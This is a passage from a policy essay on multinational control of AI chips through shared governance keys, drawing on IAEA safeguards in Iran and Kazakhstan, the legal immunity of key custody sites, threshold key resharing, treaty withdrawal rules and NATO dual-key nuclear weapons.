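The harder problem was that some staff did not understand the system. They tended to find the burden excessive, while those who understood it thought it worked but disliked the extra effort. At that point, between a quarter and a third of the stations were sending signed data. The work still takes specialist skills. In April 2026 the CTBTO offered a three-day course, *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*, on generating station keys and installing certificates. A system of governance keys would involve far fewer devices, but officials who do not understand why a step matters may still be tempted to skip it.

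### Iran's cameras

An inspector needs access to data as well as proof that they are authentic. In February 2021 Iran stopped giving the IAEA recordings from cameras it had accepted under the 2015 nuclear deal. The cameras kept running, but Iran withheld the recordings and said it would hand them over only if the United States lifted its sanctions. In June 2022, after the IAEA's board criticised Iran for failing to cooperate, Iran ordered the removal of 27 cameras. The IAEA could have confirmed that any footage it received was genuine, but it had no technical means of obtaining the footage, and the removed cameras could no longer record anything.

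The gap grew much wider in June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. By November 2026, Iran had still not let inspectors return to those sites, and the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, as Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. The IAEA last put Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade, at 440.9 kilograms. IAEA guidelines call for monthly checks of such material, but the agency has been unable to carry them out since the bombing, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

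The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of stonewalling inspectors. Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening further attacks. Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reported that Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, argued that holding Iran responsible for the disruption would mean blaming the victim. Whoever is right, the inspectors have lost track of the material, and later visits may not let them reconstruct everything that happened in between.

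Iran has also raised the host's side of Simmons's problem. It complained about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and insisted that the IAEA keep what it learns confidential. A government that expects an attack has reason to fear that a monitor's data will be used to choose targets. Reports from AI chips could create the same fear if they revealed where a country's largest data centres are.

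### Reporting on a state and restricting it

Monitoring cameras can record what a state does but can't stop it. Iran could keep enriching uranium after the cameras came down, and North Korea could continue its nuclear programme after expelling inspectors. By contrast, a state that cut its AI chips off from new rulesets would lose much of their use when the current version expired. Joint control could therefore continue after the state stopped cooperating, for as long as the chips' enclosures held. But the expiry would also give the state a much stronger reason to break into them.

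Mistakes and abuses would also matter more with chips than with cameras. Inspectors can ask questions and visit a site when camera data looks suspicious, but chips would enforce a signed ruleset without such checks. Enough compromised governance keys could halt data centres around the world, while a compromised camera might mislead inspectors about one building.

Nuclear safeguards are good evidence that rivals can agree on how to check a device, but much weaker evidence that they would accept a device that can restrict them. The host of a sensor wants proof that the sensor cannot be used for spying, and careful inspection can provide much of that proof. A state with governed chips would also want proof that its rivals could not shut down its data centres. No inspection of the equipment could prove this, because the equipment is meant to make such a shutdown possible. The state would have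 to rely on the voting rule and its control of its own key for protection.

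## Where to keep the keys, and what legal immunity protects

An approver controls its governance key only while no other government can reach the device that holds it. The United States and China would naturally keep their devices in guarded buildings at home. The European Union and the bloc of other states have no territory apart from their members', so each would need a member or outside country to host its device. An international body would also need a host if it held a key, such as a root key that authorizes chipmakers to sign firmware.

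| Site | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One international headquarters | Staff from every approver can watch one another | One host can seize or isolate everything |
| Several neutral countries | No single host can sign, if the body divides its key | More sites to guard, and the hosts may turn out to be allies |
| Each approver's own territory | No foreign official has a right to enter | Other approvers cannot easily check the device |
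| Embassy-like premises abroad | A key can survive an invasion or disaster at home | The host supplies the guards and electricity |

Because each approver signs separately, the four could mix these arrangements. The best combination is probably main keys at home, spare keys in embassy-like premises, and the body's own key divided among several neutral hosts. The last two arrangements depend on what a host promises and whether it keeps those promises.

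### What Austria grants the IAEA

The IAEA has had its seat in Vienna since the 1950s, under a headquarters agreement reproduced in *The Texts of the Agency's Agreements with the Republic of Austria* (IAEA, 1959). Austrian officials need the director general's consent to enter the premises on duty, as does anyone serving court papers there. The agency's archives are inviolable, and its property is immune from search and confiscation, wherever it is and whoever holds it.

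Austrian law still applies inside the building, except where the agreement or the IAEA's own regulations provide otherwise, so a custody body would want its agreement to spell out the protections it needs. The 1957 definition of archives covers documents, films and sound recordings but does not mention computer data, so a new agreement should name private keys, key shares and signing devices. The IAEA may also send correspondence in sealed bags with diplomatic protection, but a customs officer could dispute whether a signing device counts as correspondence.

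IAEA staff have immunity from legal process for anything they say or do in their official capacity, even after they leave the job. An Austrian court could not punish a custodian with this immunity for refusing to sign. But the immunity exists for the agency's benefit, and the IAEA must waive it if it would impede justice and waiving it would not harm the agency. Austrian citizens on the staff have weaker protection. Austria could call some of them up for national service, although it must grant a temporary deferment if the agency's essential work requires it.

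A headquarters agreement binds only the host state. The IAEA also has a general agreement, printed in the United Nations Treaty Series (1960), under which other states give its premises and property similar immunity. A custody body would need such an agreement to protect devices that passed through a third country.

### A custody body in an American court

A body with a site or staff in the United States would also have to consider lawsuits in American courts. A 1945 law gives international organisations the "same immunity from suit" as foreign governments. That immunity was almost absolute in 1945, but foreign governments have since lost it for many commercial activities. In *Jam v. International Finance Corp* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court held that international organisations get the narrower immunity that foreign governments have today.

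The International Finance Corporation, which lends to private projects in poorer countries, lent $450 million for a coal-fired power plant in Gujarat, India. Local farmers and fishermen and a village sued the corporation in Washington over pollution from the plant. The US Supreme Court held, by seven votes to one, that an international organisation has only the immunity that foreign governments have today. Perkins and Pei (2019) note in *Jam v. International Finance Corp* that the ruling overturned decades of precedent.

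The corporation had warned that such lawsuits would let one member's courts second-guess what all the members had decided together. China would have the same objection to an American judge reviewing a jointly signed ruleset. The Court thought the corporation's worry was inflated, partly because a founding charter can grant an organisation more immunity, as many charters do.

Signing a ruleset looks more like regulation than trade, so an American court would probably treat it as a sovereign act. Selling operating licences for a fee might look commercial, though, and a cloud company whose licence had lapsed could then ask a judge to order the body to renew it. The approvers should settle the question in advance by writing full immunity into the charter.

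*Jam* did not weaken the 1945 law's protection of property from search, which is in a separate clause that does not mention foreign governments. But the same law lets the president withdraw or limit any organisation's immunities under it. One approver's head of state could therefore reduce the protection of a body meant to serve all four. This is a good reason not to keep a decisive part of the body's key in the United States.

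### Estonia's servers in Luxembourg

Estonia keeps backups of important state records in Luxembourg, in what it calls a data embassy. Euronews (2019) describes a room of servers that could keep the government running if someone wiped out its main servers. The e-Estonia (2020) factsheet lists ten datasets, including the land, business and population registries.

Estonia negotiated a separate treaty rather than rely on the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, the 1961 treaty that protects embassies. Nobody knew whether a court would treat a rack of servers as an embassy, and according to Laura Kask, quoted in Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data*, Estonia did not want to be the first to test the question.

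Luxembourg told its parliament that Estonia's site is not legally an embassy and that the treaty gives no immunity to any person (Chambre des Députés, *Agreement between the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg and the Republic of Estonia*, 2017). Estonia's equipment and data are immune from seizure. Luxembourg's officials need permission to enter, but the treaty presumes it in a fire or other emergency that requires immediate action. An Estonian official made a broader claim to Euronews, calling the site "our territory, our jurisdiction". Either country can end the arrangement with 24 months' notice.

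These terms are good enough for a copy of a land registry, which is valuable mainly to Estonia, but a governance key is valuable to anyone who steals it, and a false fire alarm would give the host a lawful reason to enter the room. An approver should therefore keep only its spare key at such a site. A host that stole the spare could not sign a ruleset, and under the replacement rule suggested earlier, it would need help from two other approvers to take over the approver's vote.

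### The IAEA's uranium in Kazakhstan

The IAEA owns a reserve of low-enriched uranium, the raw material for reactor fuel, stored in a warehouse in Kazakhstan. The host agreement is in the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Agreement* (2016). The IAEA pays one euro a year for storage, and Kazakhstan provides the guards and pays for electricity and heating. The IAEA also has a contract with a local company, the Ulba Metallurgical Plant.

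The uranium is legally inviolable, but local people handle it. Kazakhstan's safety inspectors and the plant's workers, when doing their agreed tasks, may access it without asking the director general, as may anyone responding to an actual or threatened emergency. The operator must record and report each visit. The IAEA can add its own locks, seals and monitoring equipment.

Giving local inspectors access to the store itself works for uranium because a missing cylinder is easy to see. Someone who copied a key might leave no trace, so a custody body should run its own vault and let local inspectors check only the building around it.

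Leaving could also be slow. The IAEA must send Kazakhstan a list of any property at least 90 days before exporting it, and transport details at least 30 days before. A body that had to give this much notice could not lawfully evacuate its devices during a crisis. The agreement also runs for ten-year terms, and either side can decline to renew it with a year's notice, but Austria has no right to end the Vienna agreement by itself.

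### When one copy is in the wrong country

SWIFT, which carries payment messages between banks, found that its Belgian headquarters did not protect data it stored elsewhere. The Los Angeles Times' *Belgian Panel Finds SWIFT Deal With U.S. Violates EU Privacy Law* reported that SWIFT handled about 11 million transactions a day among 7,800 institutions. In June 2006 the press revealed that the US Treasury had been issuing subpoenas for SWIFT's transaction data. According to *SWIFT en het American Terrorist Finance Tracking Program*, the subpoenas covered personal data on the company's server in the United States.

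Belgium's privacy commission at first found that SWIFT had broken data protection rules. Swift (2008) reported that, after a longer review, the commission decided the company had complied with Belgian law and had been obliged to obey lawful American subpoenas. An international body with immunity from search would have stronger grounds for refusing such subpoenas. The approvers would still have to know where every copy of the keys is, because a backup in the wrong country could undo the protection of the original.

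ICANN, which manages the internet's root key, is a nonprofit corporation under California law and has no treaty immunity. Its two key sites are far apart to protect against an earthquake, but both are in the United States, so a single American court order to ICANN could cover both. The foreign volunteers at its key ceremonies have no veto, although they could publicly disclose a forced signature.

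Other countries may find this easier to tolerate because the operator of a DNS resolver can choose to trust a different root key, which the owner of a governed AI chip could not do.

### What a treaty cannot stop

Immunity works well against people who follow the host's law, such as judges, tax collectors and police officers with a warrant. It does nothing to stop a soldier whose government has decided to break the agreement. The body can complain and the host may lose a good deal of trust, but only after the device has been taken.

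The legal remedy is also slow. Under the Vienna agreement, each side chooses one arbitrator and those two choose a third. If they cannot agree, either side can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to choose, but only after six months. A ruleset valid for three months could expire twice in that time. The Luxembourg treaty allows a similar request after three months, which is still too slow for a dispute over a stolen key.

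A host can also cut off a site's electricity and other services without entering it. Austria must treat the IAEA's need for these services as equal to that of its own essential agencies. A custody body should ask its host for the same promise but not depend on it. A device that signs a few rulesets a year could run for months on stored fuel and batteries. Its tamper sensors need constant power, though, so the device should erase its key before the last battery runs out. Otherwise a thief could wait for the sensors to fail and then open the device. A long enough power cut would therefore destroy the key without giving it to anyone.

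A host country could also slowly empty a site of the people authorized to run it by delaying visas for their replacements. Austria must issue visas free of charge and "as promptly as possible", but the agreement sets no deadline. Enough custodians should live in the country to operate the site for at least one full ruleset lifetime without new arrivals.

### Seven shares, with four needed to sign

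Since no agreement can rule out seizure, the body should divide its key so that losing one site is tolerable. Suppose it creates seven shares and any four can sign. A host that can reach four shares can force a signature by threatening the custodians. If a host destroys the shares it can reach, four must remain elsewhere for the body to keep working. For *n* shares and a quorum of *k*, the number *m* within one government's reach must satisfy both conditions:

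*m* ≤ *k* − 1, to prevent forced signing

*m* ≤ *n* − *k*, to survive seizure

With seven shares and a quorum of four, both limits are three. Any other quorum would lower one of them. A quorum of three, for example, would reduce the first limit to two, and a quorum of five would reduce the second to two. Any three of five offices can use the EU's key, so no member state should host more than two of those offices.

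The limits apply equally to a group of governments acting together. Here four shares are enough either to sign or to leave everyone else unable to sign:

| Shares in each host country | Fewest hosts that could sign together or stop the rest from signing |
|---|---|
| 4, 3 | 1 |
| 3, 2, 2 | 2 |
| 2, 2, 2, 1 | 2 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 |

For example, Austria and Luxembourg might hold two shares each, and Kazakhstan, Singapore and Uruguay one each. No country exceeds the limit of three. But Austria and Luxembourg are both in the EU, which is itself an approver, and together they could sign without the other three hosts. Moving one of Luxembourg's shares to Kenya would leave the EU countries with three, too few to sign on their own.

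If one host seized three shares, the body could still sign, but only with all four of the others. If each remaining device independently had a 5% chance of failing before the body could restore the missing shares, the body would have about a 19% chance of losing the ability to sign. The four remaining holders should therefore quickly reshare the key among safer sites. They must also erase their old shares, because the three seized shares and any one old share would still reveal the key.

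### Erasure, coercion and backups

If a device erases its key share when someone opens it, a thief who opens it destroys the share instead of obtaining it. This protection does not justify giving one host more than three shares, because a government could force the staff to use the devices without opening them.

The body therefore has to count shares by the custodians' nationality as well as by location. If one American could operate the device at each of four sites in four neutral countries, the United States might obtain a signature without hosting any of the sites. It could threaten those custodians with prosecution at home, where the host countries' promises would not protect them.

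Staff who are citizens of the host country are also exposed to arrest. Under the fuel bank agreement, Kazakh citizens who work for the IAEA have immunity for their official acts but not from arrest. Kazakhstan could not prosecute such an employee for refusing to release the uranium, but it could detain them over something else.

Every device should require two custodians from different, preferably unfriendly, countries, and neither should be from the host country. Aarne and Petrie suggest a similar arrangement for chip factories, with one representative from each major bloc on site and background checks for links to intelligence agencies. The devices could also be designed to sign only after verifying the approvers' signatures on the request. Coerced custodians could then shut the body down but could not authorize anything the approvers had not approved.

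A backup of a share counts as another share in the country where it is stored. If Austria hosted three shares and Singapore sent a backup of its own share to Vienna, Austria could obtain four. The body can avoid this by making no backups, since the division already allows for the loss of three shares and resharing can replace them.

### A checklist for a proposed site

The first two questions matter most, because better legal terms cannot make up for a site's failure on either one. The figures assume seven shares, a quorum of four and rulesets that last three months.

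| Question | Acceptable answer |
|---|---|
| How many shares could the host and its close allies reach, including backups? | Three at most |
| How many shares could any one government control through its citizens on the staff? | Three at most, with two nationalities needed at every device |
| Does the agreement protect keys, shares and signing devices by name? | Yes, wherever they are and whoever holds them |
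| Who may enter without permission? | Emergency crews only, with an escort and an immediate report to all four approvers |
| Could a local court order the body to sign? | No, and the host cannot withdraw the immunity alone |
| How soon could the devices leave the country? | The same day, without a customs list |
| Could the site work without the host's electricity or new visas? | Yes, for three months |
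| What happens if someone opens a device or its battery runs low? | The device erases its share and alerts the other sites |
| Could the other sites manage if this one disappeared tonight? | Yes, and they have rehearsed both signing and resharing without it |
| Can the host end the agreement? | Only with enough notice to set up and test a replacement |

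## What happens to the keys when a state withdraws

When an approving state leaves the agreement, both its treaty obligations and its power over the chips have to end. Its foreign minister can end the obligations with a letter, but the chips will keep accepting the state's signature until an update removes its public key. If the obligations end first, the state can still vote on rules it no longer has to follow. Removing the key first leaves the state bound by rules it can no longer block.

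### The law of withdrawal

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* of 1969 sets the general rules for withdrawal. A state can leave a treaty as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties agree. If the treaty has no withdrawal clause, a state cannot leave unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. Even then, it must give at least 12 months' notice. A withdrawing state normally has to leave the whole treaty, and it can revoke its notice at any time before the notice takes effect.

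The convention also lets states out on other grounds, under strict conditions. After a material breach, the other parties can end the treaty with the offender if they all agree. A single party can suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes everyone's position, as a state's secret escape from the chip rules probably would. A state can also withdraw if the permanent loss of some indispensable object makes the treaty impossible to perform. An approver might try this argument if its only governance key burned in a fire, but not if it destroyed the key in breach of the treaty. Except in urgent cases, a state that relies on any of these grounds must allow at least three months for objections.

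Arms control treaties usually have their own withdrawal clause. Under Article X of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN disarmament office, UNODA, a party can withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardized its "supreme interests". It must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and describe the events. Bunn and Rhinelander, in *NPT Withdrawal*, explain that the notice is meant to give the Council time to deal with a withdrawal that might threaten peace.

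Two draft treaties from 2025 have much harsher terms. Both would halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) requires 12 months' notice, the same as the Outer Space Treaty, while the Chemical Weapons Convention requires only 90 days. In that time, the departing state must hand over its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment, or permanently disable them under supervision. If there is later credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence, other states may take "protective actions" against it, including sabotage and military strikes. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the handover goes beyond the withdrawal terms they found in existing treaties.

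The other draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It deals with withdrawal partly in advance. Before a member could receive chipmaking equipment, an international agency would have to consider the risk that the member would leave the treaty.

### North Korea's exit from the NPT

North Korea was the first country to announce that it had left the NPT. It had frozen its main nuclear facilities under a 1994 deal with the United States, and IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze. The deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States announced that North Korea had admitted to a uranium enrichment programme. The consortium that supplied North Korea with fuel oil under the deal then suspended deliveries. Most of these dates come from the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*:

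| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 March 1993 | North Korea gives notice of withdrawal. It suspends the notice in June, a day before it would take effect. |
| 12 December 2002 | It announces the end of the freeze and asks the IAEA to remove its seals and cameras. |
| 22 December 2002 | It starts cutting the seals and disabling the cameras itself. |
| 27 December 2002 | It orders the inspectors to leave. |
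| 6 January 2003 | The IAEA's board calls for urgent cooperation. |
| 10 January 2003 | North Korea announces its withdrawal, effective the next day. |
| 12 February 2003 | The board refers the matter to the Security Council. |
| 9 April 2003 | The Council expresses "concern". |
| 9 October 2006 | North Korea reports a nuclear test. The Council imposes sanctions five days later. |

According to Bunn and Timerbaev (2005), North Korea's stated reasons for giving notice of withdrawal from the NPT in 1993 were an American and South Korean military exercise and a lack of objectivity among IAEA inspectors, and it reinstated that notice in 2003. It argued that it had already served all but one day of the three months' notice in 1993. A fresh notice would have run until 10 April 2003, and the Acronym Institute recorded that this date passed quietly. The NPT's members and the Security Council never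 issued an agreed statement on whether the withdrawal was valid.

The approvers could avoid this dispute by agreeing that a revived notice restarts the full notice period. A harder problem is that a state planning to leave a chip agreement might break into its chips before it gives notice. North Korea began cutting seals 19 days before it announced its withdrawal, and the last IAEA inspectors took the cut seals home, leaving nuclear material unmonitored. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, a 2026 paper, still counts the inspections as a success because they exposed North Korea's violations and gave other states grounds to act.

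Iran may also withdraw from the NPT. In September 2026, lawmakers submitted a bill to leave the treaty, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). Parliament was debating the idea in November, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). Церковный's *Парламент Ирана готов срочно оформить выход страны из Договора о нераспространении* (2026) reported that parliament had registered such bills by 23 November and that the lawmaker Ebrahim Azizi said members had the will to pass them. Iran was still a party to the treaty at that time.

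One state's withdrawal can also end a treaty for everyone. The United States left the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, citing Russian violations. In 2025 Russia announced it would no longer abide by the treaty either, as Scher and colleagues note.

### Removing a departing state's key

Suppose China gives notice on 1 March 2036, and its withdrawal takes effect a year later. If each approver signs separately, every chip stores a list of four public keys. Removing China requires an update with a list of three keys and new quorum rules. But all four approvers must sign any change to the list, so China would have to sign its own removal. It might refuse, either to keep its influence or because it had stopped cooperating.

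If China stopped signing while its key stayed on the list, the quorums suggested earlier would work like this:

| Action | Approvals needed | Effect of China's absence |
|---|---|---|
| Security patch outside the rule-checking code | Any three | Each remaining approver can block it |
| Tighter numerical limit | US, China and one other | Impossible |
| Looser limit, or any other change to the rules or the code that checks them | All four | Impossible |
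| Two-week licence for large training runs | Any three | Each remaining approver can block it |

After leaving the treaty, China could also sign selectively, joining two other approvers to pass a patch that the fourth opposed.

The simplest remedy is to let three members remove the fourth without its signature, but a chip cannot distinguish a member that has left from one the others want to expel. China would be unlikely to join if the United States, the European Union and the bloc of other states could end its veto whenever they liked.

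The approvers could limit this power by requiring proof of notice. A treaty's depositary is the government or organisation that receives official notices, and the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* requires it to act impartially. The depositary could hold its own key and use it only to certify that a state had given notice and that the notice period had ended. Chips would accept a removal signed by the three remaining approvers and the depositary. A wrongful expulsion would then require all four to conspire, and the depositary could not act alone.

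The removal must cover China's spare key as well. Under the replacement rule suggested earlier, a spare key and two other approvers can install a new main key. If the chips still recognised the spare, China could get its vote back with the help of two allies.

An order removing a withdrawn state from the list of approvers should have no expiry date, unlike an ordinary approval. A chip that spent 2037 in a warehouse would still have the old list when someone switched it on in 2038. It would need to receive the removal order before it could accept a ruleset signed by the three remaining approvers.

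The three remaining states could not keep the balance that four had. Requiring two signatures for lifetime extensions would let any two states extend the old rules in secret, while requiring all three would let any one state block an extension.

### Resharing a threshold key

If the approvers held shares of one private key, they could exclude China by resharing it, without changing anything on the chips. In the earlier example, modulo 11, any two of the shares 10, 2 and 5 revealed the key, 7, because they lie on the line 7 + 3*x*. To reshare the key, the holders add a line that equals zero when *x* is zero, such as:

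*g*(*x*) = 5*x*

The new line is 7 + 8*x*, which still gives 7 at zero.

| | Holder 1 | Holder 2 | Holder 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old share | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Value of *g* (mod 11) | 5 | 10 | 4 |
| New share | 4 | 1 | 9 |

Holders 1 and 2 can check that the key has not changed, since their new shares give 2·4 − 1 = 7. In a real system they would check this against the public key, without revealing their shares. Combining an old share with a new one gives the wrong key. For example, holder 1's new share and holder 2's old one give 2·4 − 2 = 6.

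To exclude holder 3, the other two don't send it a value of *g*. Holder 3 still has its old share, 5. If it obtained holder 2's new share, 1, it would calculate 3·1 − 2·5 = −7, which is 4 modulo 11.

Nobody should know the whole of *g*, because anyone who did could convert an old share into a new one. Each continuing holder therefore contributes part of it. Holder 1 might choose 2*x* and holder 2 might choose 3*x*, and each would privately send the other the value it needs. The commitments used in distributed key generation let them check these values and confirm that each line equals zero at *x* = 0.

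If only two holders remain and both are needed, losing either share would destroy the key. A more general form of resharing can bring in a replacement. Holders 1 and 2 multiply their new shares by the usual multipliers, 2 and −1, to get 8 and 10 modulo 11, which add up to 7. Each then splits its result among the three members of the new group using a random line, for example 8 + 4*x* and 10 + 2*x*. The lines add up to 7 + 6*x*, so the members' shares are 2, 8 and 3. If the two holders used parabolas instead of lines, the new quorum would be three.

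### Why old shares remain dangerous

The continuing holders must erase their old shares, as they would after a seizure. Suppose holder 2 secretly keeps its original share, 2, and leaves a few years after holder 3. The two can combine it with holder 3's old share, 5, to calculate 3·2 − 2·5 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. This is the private key, and every chip will accept what they sign with it. Further resharing cannot prevent this, because the chips still trust the same public key.

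Inspectors cannot prove that no copy of a departed state's key share remains. Only installing a new public key in the chips removes the risk that old shares will be misused, and in the usual design the old key has to sign that change. The remaining holders should make the change before the departed states have enough shares between them to rebuild the old key. Otherwise those states could sign a rival update that installs their own key, and chips would accept whichever update arrived first.

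If the shared key needed all four holders, a single departure could make it useless, because the remaining three could neither reshare it nor sign a replacement. With separate signatures, the chip can have a special rule for removing a member, but a threshold signature doesn't identify which three holders took part.

Withdrawal is another reason to use threshold keys only inside a single approver. Suppose a country that hosted two of the EU's five key offices left the EU. The other three could reshare the key among five offices in the remaining member states, leaving the departed country's two old shares one short of a quorum. But one old share copied from another office would complete the quorum, so the EU should still ask the other approvers to install a new EU key at the next routine update.

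### Governed chips in the departing country

On 1 March 2037, China might have a million governed chips. Their owners control which updates reach them and could block the new list of approvers. The chips would go on running the old ruleset until it expired. If extending its lifetime took only one signature, China could extend the old ruleset on its own chips indefinitely. If it took three, China would need two of its former partners to sign. The former partners could lock every governed chip in China within about three months by refusing.

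It is unclear whether the remaining states would owe China anything after it withdrew. Under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a withdrawal releases both sides from further performance but preserves existing rights and legal situations, unless the treaty provides otherwise. China could argue that it had bought working chips and had a right to keep using them, and the other states could reply that it had bought chips that needed regular approval. The treaty should settle this question before any state has a reason to leave.

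Scher and colleagues suggest that states worried about withdrawal could use such a lock deliberately. Every new chip would need continuing approval from several countries, which could stop approving the chips of a state that left. The United States and China could also install kill switches in each other's chip clusters, or the parties could keep important AI infrastructure in other countries, which could confiscate or destroy it. Their draft includes none of these measures.

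A 12-month notice period would give a departing state's engineers time to break into its chips before a lock took effect, and they might start before the government gave notice. If hospitals and banks depended on the chips, the government might treat the lock as an attack.

### A departing state with its own chip factories

A lock would matter less to a country that could make its own replacements. China would need 50 months to replace a million governed chips if it made 20,000 ungoverned ones a month, but only ten months if it made 100,000 a month, which is less than the notice period in the 2025 drafts. The other approvers would therefore need to watch its factories and stockpiles as well as its data centres. Aarne and Petrie point out that no country had a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips in 2025, and suggest that states could deliberately keep it that way.

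The remaining approvers would also need a way to respond. If loosening a limit still required all of them, the EU could hold American companies to the old limit while Chinese ones trained larger models. The United States might then leave too. To avoid this, the approvers could agree in advance that if a major AI power left, any two of the remaining three could loosen the limits. This would give the others a reason to stay, but it could restart the race that the agreement was supposed to prevent.

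### Exit clauses and the decision to join

A state deciding whether to join has to consider how it might leave. It would like leaving to be easy for itself and hard for its rivals, but the same withdrawal clause applies to every member.

Aarne and Petrie's model of two blocs gives a rough idea of the stakes. Staying in the agreement is worth 1. For a leading state that expects an 80% chance of winning a race, values victory at 1.5 and sees a 20% risk of catastrophe, staying out is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 1.5, or 0.96, so the state should join.

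If the state sees a 20% chance that it will have to leave later, and leaving with locked chips is worth 0.5, joining is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.9, and the state stays out. If a milder clause raises the value of leaving to 0.85, joining is worth 0.97, which is just enough. A strict clause also makes rivals less likely to leave, an advantage this calculation does not include. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a lagging state could offer concessions to a reluctant leader, and an easier exit could be one of them.

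A long notice period gives the remaining approvers time to replace keys and test the new rules, but the departing state keeps its veto in the meantime. If China gave a year's notice, for example, it could spend that year blocking repairs to rule-checking code that it would soon stop using. The approvers could require 12 months' notice but end the departing state's veto over repairs after three months.

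On the day it joins, each approver could sign a message removing its own key, and the depositary could keep the message sealed until that state's notice period ended. The other three would then add their signatures, which would satisfy a rule that all four must sign. The depositary would need no key of its own. But if it released the message early, the other three could expel a member that had never asked to leave. The message should name only the key to remove, because a list of the remaining keys would go out of date whenever one of them changed.

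**Escrowed successor keys** are most useful with a threshold key. The approvers could create four extra keys in advance, one for each possible departure, and store the public halves on the chips. If China left, the other three would unseal their shares of the key prepared for that case, and the chips would stop accepting the old key, making its shares harmless. But the approvers would have to guard keys they might never use, and preparing for two departures would take six more keys. The chips should also require the depositary's certificate. Otherwise, any three approvers could switch to their own key while the fourth was still a member.

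After a state withdraws, its chips could revert to a baseline ruleset, if they had one that still allowed them to run existing models. Otherwise, all the approvers could sign a one-year extension for each country's chips in advance, to take effect only if that country left. Each extension would have to list the chips' serial numbers so that data centres elsewhere couldn't use it to avoid new rules.

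Each clause gives a state a reason to join and a reason to hesitate:

| Clause | Reason to join | Reason to hesitate |
|---|---|---|
| Three months' notice | It can leave quickly | So can its rivals |
| Twelve months' notice | Its rivals cannot lawfully leave at short notice | It must follow the rules for a year after deciding to go |
| Pre-signed removal | A rival that leaves loses its vote | Early release could let the others expel it |
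| Escrowed successor keys | The system survives a rival's departure | The others have a key ready that excludes it |
| Locking a departed state's chips | Its rivals have a strong reason to stay | The others could shut down its data centres |
| Fallback ruleset | Its hospitals and businesses keep working if it leaves | Leaving costs its rivals less |
| Surrender of chips and chipmaking equipment | A rival that leaves cannot easily race ahead | Leaving means giving up frontier AI |

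The combination most acceptable to the four approvers is probably 12 months' notice, removal of the departing state's key with the depositary's certificate, and a fallback ruleset. Requiring the state to surrender its chips would be safer if it complied, but it might not. North Korea removed inspectors' seals from its nuclear facilities before it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003.

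The approvers could also allow a partial withdrawal, which the Vienna Convention permits if the treaty provides for it. A state could then give up its vote and stop accepting new rulesets, but let its chips keep reporting their activity to the other states.

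## What NATO's dual-key nuclear weapons show about control by two states

No states have yet shared governance keys, so nobody knows how the approvers would behave. The nearest precedent comes from NATO. Since the late 1950s, launching some American nuclear weapons in Europe has required both the United States, which controls the warhead, and an ally, which operates the missile or aircraft.

### Two keys for one missile

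Thor was an American ballistic missile that could reach the Soviet Union from England but not from the United States. The United States first proposed to staff the British launch sites with American servicemen, which was politically awkward for the British government, according to Harrington Museum's *Thor in the United Kingdom*. In 1957 the two governments agreed that Royal Air Force (RAF) crews would operate the missiles and the warheads would stay under American control, as American law required. From 1958, the United States delivered 60 missiles, which equipped 20 RAF squadrons.

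The British and American air forces mounted the warheads on the missiles and gave each side a key. The British officer's key started the missile and the American officer's key armed the warhead. This arrangement cut the launch time to 15 minutes. Storing all the warheads at one American base would have been the simplest way to keep control of them, but it could then have taken up to 57 hours to make the missiles ready. The Federation of American Scientists describes an American detachment that kept custody of the warheads, maintained them and received the American orders to release them. Each government could therefore send its decision to its own officer, much as each approver of a chip policy update would sign with its own key.

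Italy and Turkey received a similar missile, Jupiter, around 1961. The US Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) describes a launch panel with two keys, one held by the American custodian and the other by an officer of the ally's missile unit. The department accepted that this gave the two countries joint control of the missile. But it argued that the United States still had full possession of the warhead, because nobody could launch without the American custodian.

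The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 strained the British arrangement. Crews made 59 of the 60 Thors ready to fire, but American strategic forces went to a higher state of alert than the RAF, so two officers responsible for the same missile were working under different orders.

### The sentry on the runway

Allied aircraft had no second key. In January 1960 NATO's supreme commander in Europe, an American general, decided to put some of them on alert with complete American nuclear weapons aboard. The order took effect that July. Squadrons he considered capable kept two aircraft ready to leave within 15 minutes.

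Later that year, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy visited 15 nuclear sites in eight countries. The textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control* quotes an account of the trip by Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser. At a German airfield, the visitors saw a fully armed aircraft with a German pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When asked what he would do if the pilot tried to take off without permission, the sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a physicist advising the committee, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

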